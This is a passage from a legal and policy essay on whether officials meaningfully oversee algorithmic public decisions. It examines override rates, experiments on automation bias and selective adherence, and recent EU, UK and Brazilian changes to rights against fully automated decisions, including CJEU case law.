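Selective adherence means following the output when it fits one's prejudice. An official might check the payslips of tenants with familiar surnames but approve the withdrawal straight away for tenants with foreign ones. More time or training may not help, since this official knows how to check a file and does so for some people. Selective adherence is also harder to detect, because each approval can look reasonable by itself and the pattern only appears when someone compares how the official treats different groups.

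People can also err in the other direction through algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when it is better than their own judgment. An official with this tendency often overrides the software, which can easily be mistaken for independence.

### Override rates in Poland, Catalonia and Spain

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the program scored every entry from 0 to 8 and added up the scores. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of the unemployed ended up in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III had little access to training or subsidised jobs.

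Formally, the program only advised the official, who could change the profile. Officials did so in about 0.6% of cases, according to a figure publicised by Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights foundation.

The low override rate partly reflects how hard it was to override the program, so staff did not necessarily agree with it in the other 99.4% of cases. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff were reluctant to override the program even though they were critical of it. They attribute this reluctance partly to the policy itself and to how job centres were organised. HIIG also notes that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category.

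Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska also found that staff worked around the program without openly correcting it. This would have been easy during the interview. One question, about the main obstacle to returning to work, had 22 set answers, and an official who disliked the likely result could have entered a different answer. No statistic would count that as an override. So officials may have influenced more than 0.6% of profiles, but in a way that nobody could review.

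Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate risks such as reoffending, and its estimates inform decisions on leave and parole. The newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it in about 3% of cases. But staff also supply many of the ratings from which RisCanvi calculates the risk. If a psychologist rates a prisoner as impulsive and the tool reports a high risk, the psychologist has little reason to disagree. A low rate of disagreement may therefore mean that the tool repeats what staff already thought.

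Spanish police use VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and the risk level it produces determines how much protection she gets. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the remaining 5% does not show how often they thought the tool had overestimated the risk.

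It is also difficult to check afterwards whether the official or the tool was right. If VioGén rates a woman at high risk and nobody attacks her, the rating may have been wrong, or the police protection may have worked. Similarly, when prisoners stay in prison because of a high RisCanvi score, nobody learns what they would have done outside.

### What an override rate can show

An override rate depends on three things: the share of recommendations that are wrong (*e*), the share of those mistakes that officials catch (*c*), and the share of correct recommendations that they override by mistake (*f*). The rate is then

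*e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

If Polish officials never overrode a correct profile, so that *f* is zero, an override rate of 0.6% could mean that the program was wrong in 0.6% of cases and they caught every mistake, or that it was wrong in 12% of cases and they caught one mistake in twenty.

A very low override rate is still useful evidence if someone has measured the tool's accuracy separately. If an audit found that 12% of the profiles were wrong, the 0.6% rate would mean that officials caught at most a twentieth of the mistakes. A rate of zero over many thousands of cases would be suspicious even without an audit, since few tools are perfect. But a higher rate is not necessarily better, because officials may be overriding correct profiles.

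In the tenant's case, it is fairly clear what counts as a wrong result, because a court can settle how the statute applies. It is less clear for a jobseeker's profile, which reflects a policy about who should get scarce help. An audit of such profiles could only compare the program's result with what experienced officials would have decided after reading the file.

### Experiments on following advice

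Experiments get around this problem because the researchers control the advice. The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three in the Netherlands and published them in 2023. In the first, about 600 participants judged teachers' performance. The researchers gave them a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

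The second experiment, with about 900 participants, confirmed this and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

The third experiment, with more than 1,300 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory risk model. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence in general, and one experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

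The results on automation bias are also only partly reassuring, because people who trusted an algorithm no more than an expert may still have trusted both too much. If an official accepts a wrong recommendation and ends a tenant's benefit, the tenant is harmed even if the official would have believed a colleague just as readily.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. Officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. This resembles selective adherence, except that professional judgment is not necessarily prejudice. The researchers point out that officers may correct faulty advice, but a fair system cannot be relied on to correct biased officers.

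Explanations did not affect the officers' trust in the recommendations. This is a problem for laws based on the idea that officials will oversee a system better once they understand its output. An explanation may still help the person affected, who knows things about the case that the official doesn't.

### The Joint Research Centre's study of discrimination

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran a larger experiment in 2023, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The participants were 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, not public officials.

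The researchers had 528 ordinary people add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay money lent to them. They then trained AI models to predict how well people did. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics, which reduced their accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

Each professional chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic one. They earned more if the applicant they picked had performed well. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

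The warning made little difference, as participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they stopped favouring women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

Yet they did not follow the AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant two steps above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore interpret this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible, because advice that people often ignore can still shift the average outcome.

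The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the kind of applicant they preferred. But participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with the fair AI, with the generic AI and with no AI, so the AI neither stopped people from following their prejudices nor gave those prejudices more weight.

The setting also differed from a benefits office, where an official with the tenant's payslips can find a fact that was missing from the program's data. The professionals saw the same data as the AI, so they could only weigh it differently.

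### How far later work confirms the older findings

Most of this work is several years old. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the AI Act, cites a 2022 online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect advice. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The article also mentions child welfare workers who did correct an algorithm's mistakes. Those workers may have had information that the algorithm lacked.

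The later experiments confirm that involving a human does not reliably remove mistakes or discrimination, but not that people generally defer to machines. The Joint Research Centre's participants did rather the opposite. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, also warned that adding a human does not by itself ensure better outcomes (EDPS (2025)).

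The experiments with police officers and professionals used systems that gave a recommendation with a short explanation or a set of grades. Current language models can write a complete draft decision with reasons. A draft that lists the wages month by month could make the tenant's €2,800 easier to notice, or its confident wording could discourage the official from checking. The results for simpler tools don't show which effect would be stronger.

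### Green's argument against oversight rules

The American researcher Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies. The policies depend on people being able to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and Green thinks the evidence contradicts this. The rules therefore offer little protection, but they let a government justify a flawed system by pointing to the official who supervises it. If something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame that official.

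Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a say on whether the agencies may go ahead.

The tenant's case fits this argument well. The agency could fix the late-wages mistake once, in the program. If it instead has an official approve each withdrawal, it can claim to have a safeguard, and the official becomes responsible for a mistake that someone else programmed. The EDPS also warns against using a human to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

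When complaints about an algorithm failed in the French rulings that Ducros and colleagues collected, the usual reason was that an official had been involved. This is some evidence that an official's involvement can protect a system from scrutiny. Some of those officials may have examined the evidence carefully, but even then the algorithm itself was not reviewed.

Green's claim about people's abilities is harder to accept as a general rule. The experiments show that oversight often fails, but whether it works seems to depend on the task and on what the overseer knows. If the official handling the tenant's case sees the payslips and has time to read them, spotting December's wages is not difficult.

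### Testing, audits and protected time

Walter would use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the particular application. The Parliament Magazine article likewise calls for mandatory tests of human oversight.

Walter and Green both want evidence, but they differ on what should happen without it. If tests showed that officials catch only 10% of wrong withdrawals, an agency could use Walter's principle to drop the officials and keep the software. Under Green's proposal, the agency would have to stop using the software until it found oversight that worked. The second outcome is safer for the tenant, unless officials working alone would make more mistakes than the software. A good test should therefore also include a group of officials who decide without the software, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment did.

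Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, proposes making the agency responsible for the quality of its overseers. The agency would set standards for their skills and knowledge, assess their performance continuously, and include that assessment in the data protection impact assessment that the GDPR already requires. A regulator could then inspect the oversight, although an agency that assesses its own staff has a reason to be lenient.

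Audits of the software complement overseers. An auditor who finds the late-wages mistake can have it corrected for everyone, while an overseer has to catch it again in each file. But auditors mostly find the kinds of mistakes they look for. An overseer who reads individual files may notice one that nobody expected, though the agency needs a way for overseers to report it.

Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of decisions made with AI, including the overrides. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override and complained that they never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Without that feedback, an official cannot know whether to trust the AI more or less.

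Officials also need time, and an agency can give them more for each case by having them review fewer cases. *El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* (Tahirí Moreno, 2023) proposes that the law presume unfavourable automated decisions to be fallible. Unfavourable decisions would require human supervision and reasons in ordinary language, while favourable ones would take effect without supervision. An official who has to approve 210 results in a seven-hour day has two minutes for each, but would have twenty if only the 21 withdrawals among them needed approval.

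This division works less well when a favourable decision can do harm later. If the program pays a tenant too much and nobody checks, the agency may demand the money back after the tenant has spent it. And when places are limited, as in Poland's programmes for the unemployed, one person's favourable result may exclude somebody else.

### How to tell a real decision from a nominal one

An agency can measure whether its officials really decide, but the total number of overrides isn't enough. In an invented example, two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations to withdraw a benefit, of which 300 are wrong. Each office overrides 150 recommendations.

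| Type of recommendation | Number in each office | Overridden in office A | Overridden in office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, because a wage arrived late | 200 | 130 | 10 |
| Wrong, because the wages belong to someone else | 100 | 15 | 20 |
| Correct | 9,700 | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 10,000 | 150 | 150 |

Both offices have an override rate of 1.5%, but office A catches 48% of the mistakes and office B only 10%. Office A's officials meaningfully decide about late wages, although they miss most cases of mistaken identity. Perhaps they see the payslips but nothing that confirms who earned the money. Office B mostly overrides correct recommendations, so its officials may be acting on sympathy or guesswork. The agency would also have to compare these figures across groups of tenants to detect selective adherence.

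To find out which recommendations are wrong, the agency needs to have experienced officials decide a random sample of files again without seeing the software's result. A sample of 500 would contain about 15 mistakes, which is probably enough to show a difference between office A and office B, but too few to compare types of error. To compare those, the agency could add test files with known mistakes to the officials' queues, say 50 with late wages and 50 with mistaken identity, and make sure that no real person loses a benefit as a result.

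Catching mistakes also requires authority. An agency should record what an official must do to approve a recommendation and to reject one. If approval takes one click while rejection takes a written justification and a manager's signature, the official formally has a choice, but the procedure favours approval. An official who can correct results in only one direction, like the officers using VioGén, has the authority to correct only some of the mistakes.

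The official also needs information beyond the recommendation, which in the tenant's case means the payslips or an answer from the employer. An official who sees only the figure of €1,867 and the limit of €1,500 cannot discover the mistake, however much time the agency allows. Logs can show whether officials opened the documents before they approved the withdrawal.

Minutes per case are easy to measure but can be misread. A file may stay open during a phone call, and an experienced official may need only a minute for a simple case. Short times are most informative when nobody could have done the work that quickly. If reading three payslips takes at least two minutes and officials approve most withdrawals in twenty seconds, they are not reading the payslips in those cases. The agency should also check busy days separately, since the average can look reasonable even if officials rushed through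 a queue in one afternoon.

The last thing to measure is what happens to officials who disagree. BlueSky Thinking's *Workers Are Punished For Overriding AI Decisions* reports research in which workers who overrode an AI were often penalised even though their own decision was better. The research was not about public officials, but they may have similar reasons to be careful. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

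If managers review only overrides, an official who wrongly continues a benefit may have to explain the decision, while one who wrongly approves a withdrawal can blame the software. Approving is then safer for the official, even when the payslips show a mistake. The agency can reduce that pressure by reviewing equal shares of approvals and overrides, and by comparing how each kind of mistake affects officials' appraisals and promotions.

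## Have these protections already been weakened?

These protections have already been weakened, so far most clearly outside the EU. In the United Kingdom, most automated decisions about people no longer need a law that authorises them, and Brazil no longer requires that a person conduct the reviews of automated decisions. The EU has postponed the AI Act's oversight duties by sixteen months. It has not changed Article 22 of the GDPR, but the Commission proposed changes in November 2025 and negotiations are still open.

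Protection can shrink in three ways. Suppose the law entitles a tenant to have a caseworker review the withdrawal of housing benefit. Parliament can weaken the law by removing the right to that review, much as France relaxed its 1978 ban on fully automated decisions in 2018. It can keep the text but delay its application by two years. Or it can do nothing while the agency halves the number of caseworkers, so that the same text has less effect. The tenant may be equally badly off in all three cases, but the staffing cut does not show up in legislation.

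### The Commission's rewrite of Article 22

On 19 November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, which consists of two proposals. One amends the AI Act, and the other amends the GDPR and several other data laws. According to a cover note to a draft from June, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Commission has said that the data proposal is not meant to weaken protections and that it keeps the same standards for fundamental rights.

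Article 22 currently begins with a right not to be subject to a fully automated decision. The Commission's version replaces that opening with a rule that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. These are the existing three exceptions, and people can still obtain human intervention when a decision rests on contract or consent.

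The new wording is more defensible than its critics tend to admit. Lawyers argued for years over whether Article 22 was a ban or only a right to object, and "may … only where" reads more like a ban than the current text does. If the housing agency automatically withdrew a benefit without a law authorising it to do so, it would break either version of the rule.

The tenant could still find it harder to enforce the protection in court. Under Article 77 of the GDPR, anyone can complain to the regulator about unlawful processing of their data. Article 79, on going to court, is narrower, because it requires people to consider that their *rights* under the regulation have been infringed. An agency could then argue that the new Article 22 sets out what authorities may do and gives the tenant no right to enforce. The argument might well fail, since EU courts often infer individual rights from prohibitions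 and the article would remain in the GDPR's chapter on rights. But the tenant would have to prove that the right exists, which nobody can dispute today.

The wording also matters because courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, but have less reason to read a list of permitted cases that way. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, warns that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. That seems exaggerated for public authorities, which would still need a law authorising such decisions. The concern is more justified for companies, because of a second change.

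### Decisions a human could have made

The Commission wanted the contract exception to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The exception covers only decisions that are necessary for a contract, and the WP29 interpreted "necessary" strictly in its guidelines. The Commission's addition would remove the argument that automation is unnecessary if, for example, a bank employee could assess a loan application just as well.

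Defenders can reply that a person could, in principle, make almost any decision. If that alone ruled out automation, the exception would hardly ever apply, and a company offering instant small loans could not rely on it.

This dispute matters little for public authorities, because housing benefit does not rest on a contract. It would matter where a public body acts like a private one. For example, a municipal landlord that signs leases could use software to reject applicants for a flat, even though its staff could read the applications.

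### The Council puts the right back

The Council of the European Union, in which national governments negotiate EU laws, soon moved away from the Commission's version. It asked member states for written comments by 26 January 2026. On 10 February, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the proposal. Ten days later, the Council's presidency circulated its first compromise, the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed the fact that the restructuring of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The timing suggests that the regulators had some influence, but governments had sent in comments before the opinion came out, so it is hard to tell who persuaded the presidency.

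The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, amends Article 22 but again opens it with the right not to be subject to an automated decision. Part of the Commission's point about the contract exception remains in recital 38. According to that recital in both the May and June drafts, the fact that a human could also have taken a decision does not rule out automating it. The recital adds that a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one.

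The Truth on the Market commentary *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes how much of the reform the Council removed, and notes that what remains has largely moved into recitals and EDPB guidance. Recitals are not binding, but a court could rely on recital 38 to allow more automation, just as the CJEU in SCHUFA relied on a recital to require human intervention.

The May draft also left the main gap for public authorities open, because it still didn't expressly require an authorising law to provide for human intervention. If the EU re-enacts the article in this form, a government could argue that the legislature knew about the SCHUFA judgment and chose not to write the judgment's requirement into the text. A tenant could answer that the legislature accepted the judgment by leaving the provision unchanged. Both arguments are credible, which is a reason to settle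 the point in the article itself.

In June the presidency asked ambassadors to approve a negotiating mandate, but they did not agree on one until 21 October. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes a failed attempt two weeks earlier and last-minute changes to protect trade secrets, which Germany reportedly considered non-negotiable. Helen McEntee, the Irish minister whose government led the talks, defended the result as "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, is more critical and finds that the Council would make it easier to use data, often at the expense of data protection.

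Neither McEntee's defence nor Rudl's criticism is specifically about Article 22. If the mandate keeps the May wording on that article, the Council will enter the negotiations defending a right rather than a list of permitted decisions.

The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and negotiations on the final text cannot start until it does. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees, published on 25 June, largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The privacy organisation noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP, the largest group, as weakening privacy, according to Rijo.

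So far, ordinary politics has done much of what a non-regression rule would do. But nothing obliged the Council to restore the right, and a different set of governments might not have. Under a non-regression rule, the Commission would have had to show in November 2025 that its wording preserved the existing level of protection, instead of just declaring that it did.

### Requests for an explanation

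The data proposal's changes to the right of access get less attention in debates on automation, but they could affect tenants more. Since the Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, people can use this right, set out in Article 15 of the GDPR, to demand an explanation of an automated decision. The Commission wants to let organisations refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". Organisations would also need less proof that a request is excessive.

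A tenant who asks how the agency arrived at €1,867 wants the benefit back, and the agency could argue that this is a purpose other than data protection. Under current law the purpose doesn't matter much. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could get a free first copy of medical records to prepare a claim against a dentist. The tenant could reply that checking whether the agency used the right figures is what data protection is for, and that contesting a decision is not abuse. But the tenant would still face a new dispute while having no income to cover the rent.

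The Commission is responding to a real problem. Its examples include people who make a request hoping the company will refuse, so they can demand compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Small organisations may find it cheaper to pay than to answer.

The Council's May draft fits these examples better because it requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. Unfortunately, its recital also mentions requests made with the deliberate intention to "adversely affect and burden public authorities". Suppose a tenants' association wants explanations after a faulty run of the program and helps 500 people send the same request. The requests would burden the agency, but it would have to prove that this was the aim. That should be difficult, though the attempt could cause months of delay.

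Other parts of the proposal are less concerning. The Commission would let some organisations collect people's data without giving them the usual information, but not if the organisations make automated decisions covered by Article 22. The May draft's recital also excludes relations with public authorities from this exemption.

### The postponed duties of the AI Act

The other half of the Digital Omnibus is already law, as Regulation 2026/1744. The Council adopted it on 29 June 2026, according to its voting record (Council of the European Union, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). It postponed the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including human oversight, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

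The official reason for postponing the duties is that preparations were late. According to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*, the compromise text cites delays in technical standards, guidance and the national authorities that enforce the Act. The Commission had missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on which systems are high-risk. An agency forced to comply in August would have had to guess what a supplier's oversight screen should contain, and might have paid for the work twice. The Commission had originally proposed a start date that depended on when the standards were ready, but the EU chose a fixed date, so everyone knows when the duties begin.

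One objection to the delay is that it rewards the institutions that caused it and disadvantages people who had no part in it. The strongest objection seems to be that the delay is broader than the reason given for it, because this holds even if the defenders are right about standards. A supplier may need standards to design an oversight screen, but an agency doesn't need them to tell tenants that it uses a high-risk system, keep logs or put a competent official in charge. The EU could have postponed the suppliers' duties and let these simpler ones start on time.

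The delay can also last much longer than sixteen months, because by moving the start date, the EU also moved the cut-off for the extra time that older public-sector systems get:

| When the first system of its type came into use | Deadline before the change | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 2 August 2030 | 2 August 2030 |
| September 2026 | From first use | 2 August 2030 |
| January 2028 | From first use | From first use |

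If the housing agency introduced a new learning system in September 2026, the tenant may wait almost four years for oversight that the original Act required from the first day. Agencies also have a reason to install new systems before December 2027.

Whether any of this is a regression depends on the baseline. No agency had to assign anyone to oversee such a system on 1 August 2026, and none had to on 3 August, so people lost a protection that the legislature had promised them in 2024 but that did not yet apply. A non-regression rule that protected only duties that already applied would have allowed the whole postponement and given legislatures an incentive to attach distant dates to every new right.

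### The United Kingdom drops the authorising law

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 when it left the EU. In February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR.

Under the old rules, a British authority in practice needed a law that required or authorised it to automate a serious decision. It then had to notify the person affected in writing. That person had a month to ask the authority to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not fully automated.

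The new rules permit most automated decisions as long as the authority provides safeguards. The authority still needs a general legal basis for using the data, such as its statutory task of paying housing benefit, but no law has to authorise the automation. It must give the tenant information about the decision and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, so the rules have changed less for benefits that depend on someone's health.

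The case for the change is that safeguards help people more than a list of exceptions does. A tenant who gets a wrong decision needs someone to check their payslip, and parliament's authorisation of the program doesn't provide that. UK statute also now defines a fully automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, a test that in the EU rests on guidance and case law. In December 2025 the European Commission renewed its finding that UK data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's, but that finding covers the framework as a whole, so it isn't evidence that this right is as strong as before.

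The UK no longer requires a public decision before an authority automates fully. When an authority needs a law to do this, a minister has to ask for it, and people can object before the first letter is sent. Now a housing authority can switch to automated withdrawals on its own initiative, and the tenant finds out afterwards. The right to demand a decision that is not fully automated has also become a right to human intervention, which may or may not be weaker, depending on what the person who intervenes has to do.

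Ministers have also gained the power to specify by regulation, with parliament's approval, which cases count as having meaningful human involvement. They cannot use regulations to amend the article that lists the safeguards, but they could reduce the number of decisions it covers. If a regulation declared that an official's click on a recommendation to withdraw a benefit was meaningful involvement, those withdrawals would no longer be fully automated and the safeguards would no longer apply. Ministers could also use the power to raise the standard, for example by excluding approvals given within seconds. A non-regression rule could let them tighten the definition but not loosen it.

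### Brazil's review without a person

Brazil's general data protection law of August 2018 originally let people ask for a natural person to review decisions based solely on automated processing. In December 2018, before the law took effect, the president issued a provisional measure that deleted the requirement for a natural person. Congress tried to restore a softer version in 2019, which left the details to the data protection authority and allowed it to consider an organisation's size and how much data it processed. President Bolsonaro vetoed this provision, and Congress let the veto stand. The law has applied since September 2020, and it gives people a right to a review but doesn't guarantee that a human will carry it out.

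The law doesn't require the second program to be different from the first, so in the tenant's case the agency could run the same program again and get the same €1,867. A review without a person can still be useful, since a better program might compare the wage records with the payslips and find the mistake.

The government justified the veto mainly by its effects on business. It argued that human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would interfere with credit scoring and reduce the supply of loans. These are serious reasons in a country where many people struggle to get credit, but they have almost nothing to do with public administration. Because the law also covers public bodies, the veto removed the guarantee for people whose benefits the state withdraws, for the sake of lenders and start-ups. Congress's version, which would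 have allowed for differences between organisations, was closer to a sensible compromise.

Brazil is the clearest example of what a non-regression rule would prevent, because deleting a few words removed the right to human involvement and nothing was added in its place. But that right, like the one in the AI Act, had never applied. By contrast, the British change removed a requirement that had been in force for years, but added safeguards that defenders can present as compensation.

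### When the text stays the same

Losses that involve no new law are the hardest to detect. An agency can keep raising the number of recommendations each official has to check in a day. Article 22 doesn't change, but at some point the official stops reading applicants' payslips and the decisions become fully automated in practice. The agency may have good reasons, since tenants who apply for a benefit also suffer when the queue is long and the agency can't afford more staff.

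Showing that protection has weakened requires at least two measurements taken in the same way, and none of the studies of officials discussed earlier provides them. The Polish officials who profiled jobseekers overrode the program in only 0.6% of cases, but that figure doesn't show whether they were more independent in the program's first year than in its last. French authorities rarely disclose how their algorithms work, but the duty to disclose may never have worked well.

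A legal protection can also become stronger without any change to its text. In 2023, the EU Court of Justice's SCHUFA judgment extended Article 22 of the GDPR to scores on which a bank draws strongly. A later judgment could narrow the article again, also without an amendment. Comparing only the GDPR's wording in 2018, 2023 and 2026 would therefore miss at least one change in how it applies to automated decisions.

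Truth on the Market, which favors lighter rules, makes the related complaint that changing the GDPR's text will achieve little unless authorities also change how they enforce it. Keeping the text likewise does little to preserve a protection if enforcement weakens. A regulator could check for this by repeating the test with planted late-wage files at the housing agency every spring. If officials caught 40 out of 50 one year and 15 the next, the protection would have weakened even if the statute hadn't changed.

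## Does higher law already prevent a rollback?

Higher law would limit a rollback of human decision rights but not prevent one. If the EU repealed Article 22 of the GDPR, the tenant could still see the data behind a decision and go to court. People flagged by software as suspects could probably still insist that a person check the result. But people would have a general right to a human decision only where national law grants one, and an ordinary majority can repeal most national law.

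Nearly all the higher-ranking rules set a minimum, so a legislature whose laws give more protection may cut it back to that level. The CJEU has developed one real non-regression rule, but has used it to protect judges.

All this assumes that the rest of the GDPR survives, which is likely. The EU treaties require the European Parliament and the Council to have rules on data protection, so the two institutions could not repeal the whole regulation without replacing it. That requirement doesn't mention automated decisions.

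### What the EU Charter would still guarantee

Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data. Authorities must process data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate ground in law. People may see their data and have mistakes corrected, and an independent authority supervises compliance. The article doesn't mention automated decisions either, so a tenant would have to argue that withdrawing someone's rent money is unfair when nobody has looked at the file. A court could accept that argument, but it could also find a program fair if the program treats everyone alike and corrects its mistakes quickly.

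Article 41 gives people the right to a hearing before an adverse decision, access to their file, and reasons, but it binds only the EU's own institutions and agencies. The CJEU confirmed in 2014 that people cannot rely on it against a national authority. It would help a job applicant rejected by an EU agency's software. That applicant needs it less than the tenant does, because the EU institutions' own data protection regulation contains a close copy of Article 22 that would survive a repeal of the original.

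National authorities acting within the scope of EU law have a similar duty to hear people. In *Kamino* (2014), a case about customs duties, the CJEU held that a hearing after the decision is not enough unless the person can have the demand suspended in the meantime. Under that rule, the housing agency would have to either hear the tenant first or let the tenant have the withdrawal suspended. But EU law does not usually govern housing benefit as it does customs duties. The GDPR covers the agency's use of the tenant's data, so Article 8 of the Charter applies, but it is much less certain that the agency must therefore also hear the tenant about the benefit itself.

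If an authority violates someone's rights under EU law, Article 47 guarantees them an effective remedy before an independent court. The tenant would therefore eventually reach a human judge, though perhaps months after the payments stopped. Article 47 does not guarantee that a human caseworker will handle the case before then.

Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect their essence, and be necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. This test asks whether the new limit is justified, regardless of how well people were protected before, so the Charter provides no baseline for measuring a rollback. Article 53, titled "Level of protection", only prevents anyone from reading the Charter as a reason to cut back rights found in other laws. A legislature remains free to repeal those laws.

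A government or an EU institution can ask the CJEU to annul an EU regulation, normally within two months of publication. An individual can rarely challenge one directly, so the tenant would have to sue the agency in a national court, which could refer questions to the CJEU. Because judges find it easier to strike down a rule than to supply a missing one, the tenant would do best to ask the CJEU to interpret what was left of the GDPR as requiring a human check. The court has already done something similar in its case law on surveillance.

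### Human checks in surveillance cases

Opinion 1/15, from July 2017, concerned a draft agreement to send Canada the booking records of air passengers (passenger name records, or PNR data). Canada would compare the records automatically with databases and with criteria that indicated a risk. Because the records were unverified and such comparisons always produce some errors, the CJEU held that a person had to re-examine each match before Canada took any measure against a passenger. But the court derived this requirement from the draft itself, which already ruled out seriously adverse decisions based on automated processing alone.

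*La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), decided in October 2020, is a better precedent because the CJEU had no such clause to rely on. French law let the state order telecoms companies to run algorithms over traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The digital rights group that now contests the CNAF's risk score was among the challengers. The CJEU allowed the analysis only during a serious threat to national security, with review by a court or an independent body. It also required an individual re-examination "by non-automated means" before any adverse measure, such as following someone's communications in real time. The EU's directive on electronic communications has no provision on automated decisions, but the court derived this requirement by interpreting the directive in the light of the Charter.

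In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU examined the EU's own passenger name record (PNR) directive. This was the second time it had tested a PNR system against the Charter, as Irion (2022) notes in *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive*. The directive already required a person to review each match, and barred seriously adverse decisions based on automated processing alone. The CJEU added that states must give the reviewing officers clear and precise rules, so that they all check matches in the same way and without discriminating. The court had good reason to take this review seriously, since figures it cited showed that at least five out of every six people the software flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches.

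The directive also requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the CJEU concluded that this rules out self-learning systems. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes a passage that describes these as systems "capable of modifying without human intervention or review the assessment process". This description is close to the French condition of 2018 and leaves the same doubt about models that an authority trains once and then freezes.

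But the CJEU gave a second reason, which does not depend on the word "pre-determined". If nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may lose the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees. This applies equally to a frozen model whose results nobody can explain.

The criteria must also cover facts in a passenger's favour, and must not discriminate, even indirectly. *Regulating algorithmic discrimination through adjudication* (2023) calls the judgment a landmark for this reason. In the tenant's case, two ordinary months at €1,400 would be such a fact, but the averaging program does not use them as evidence about January.

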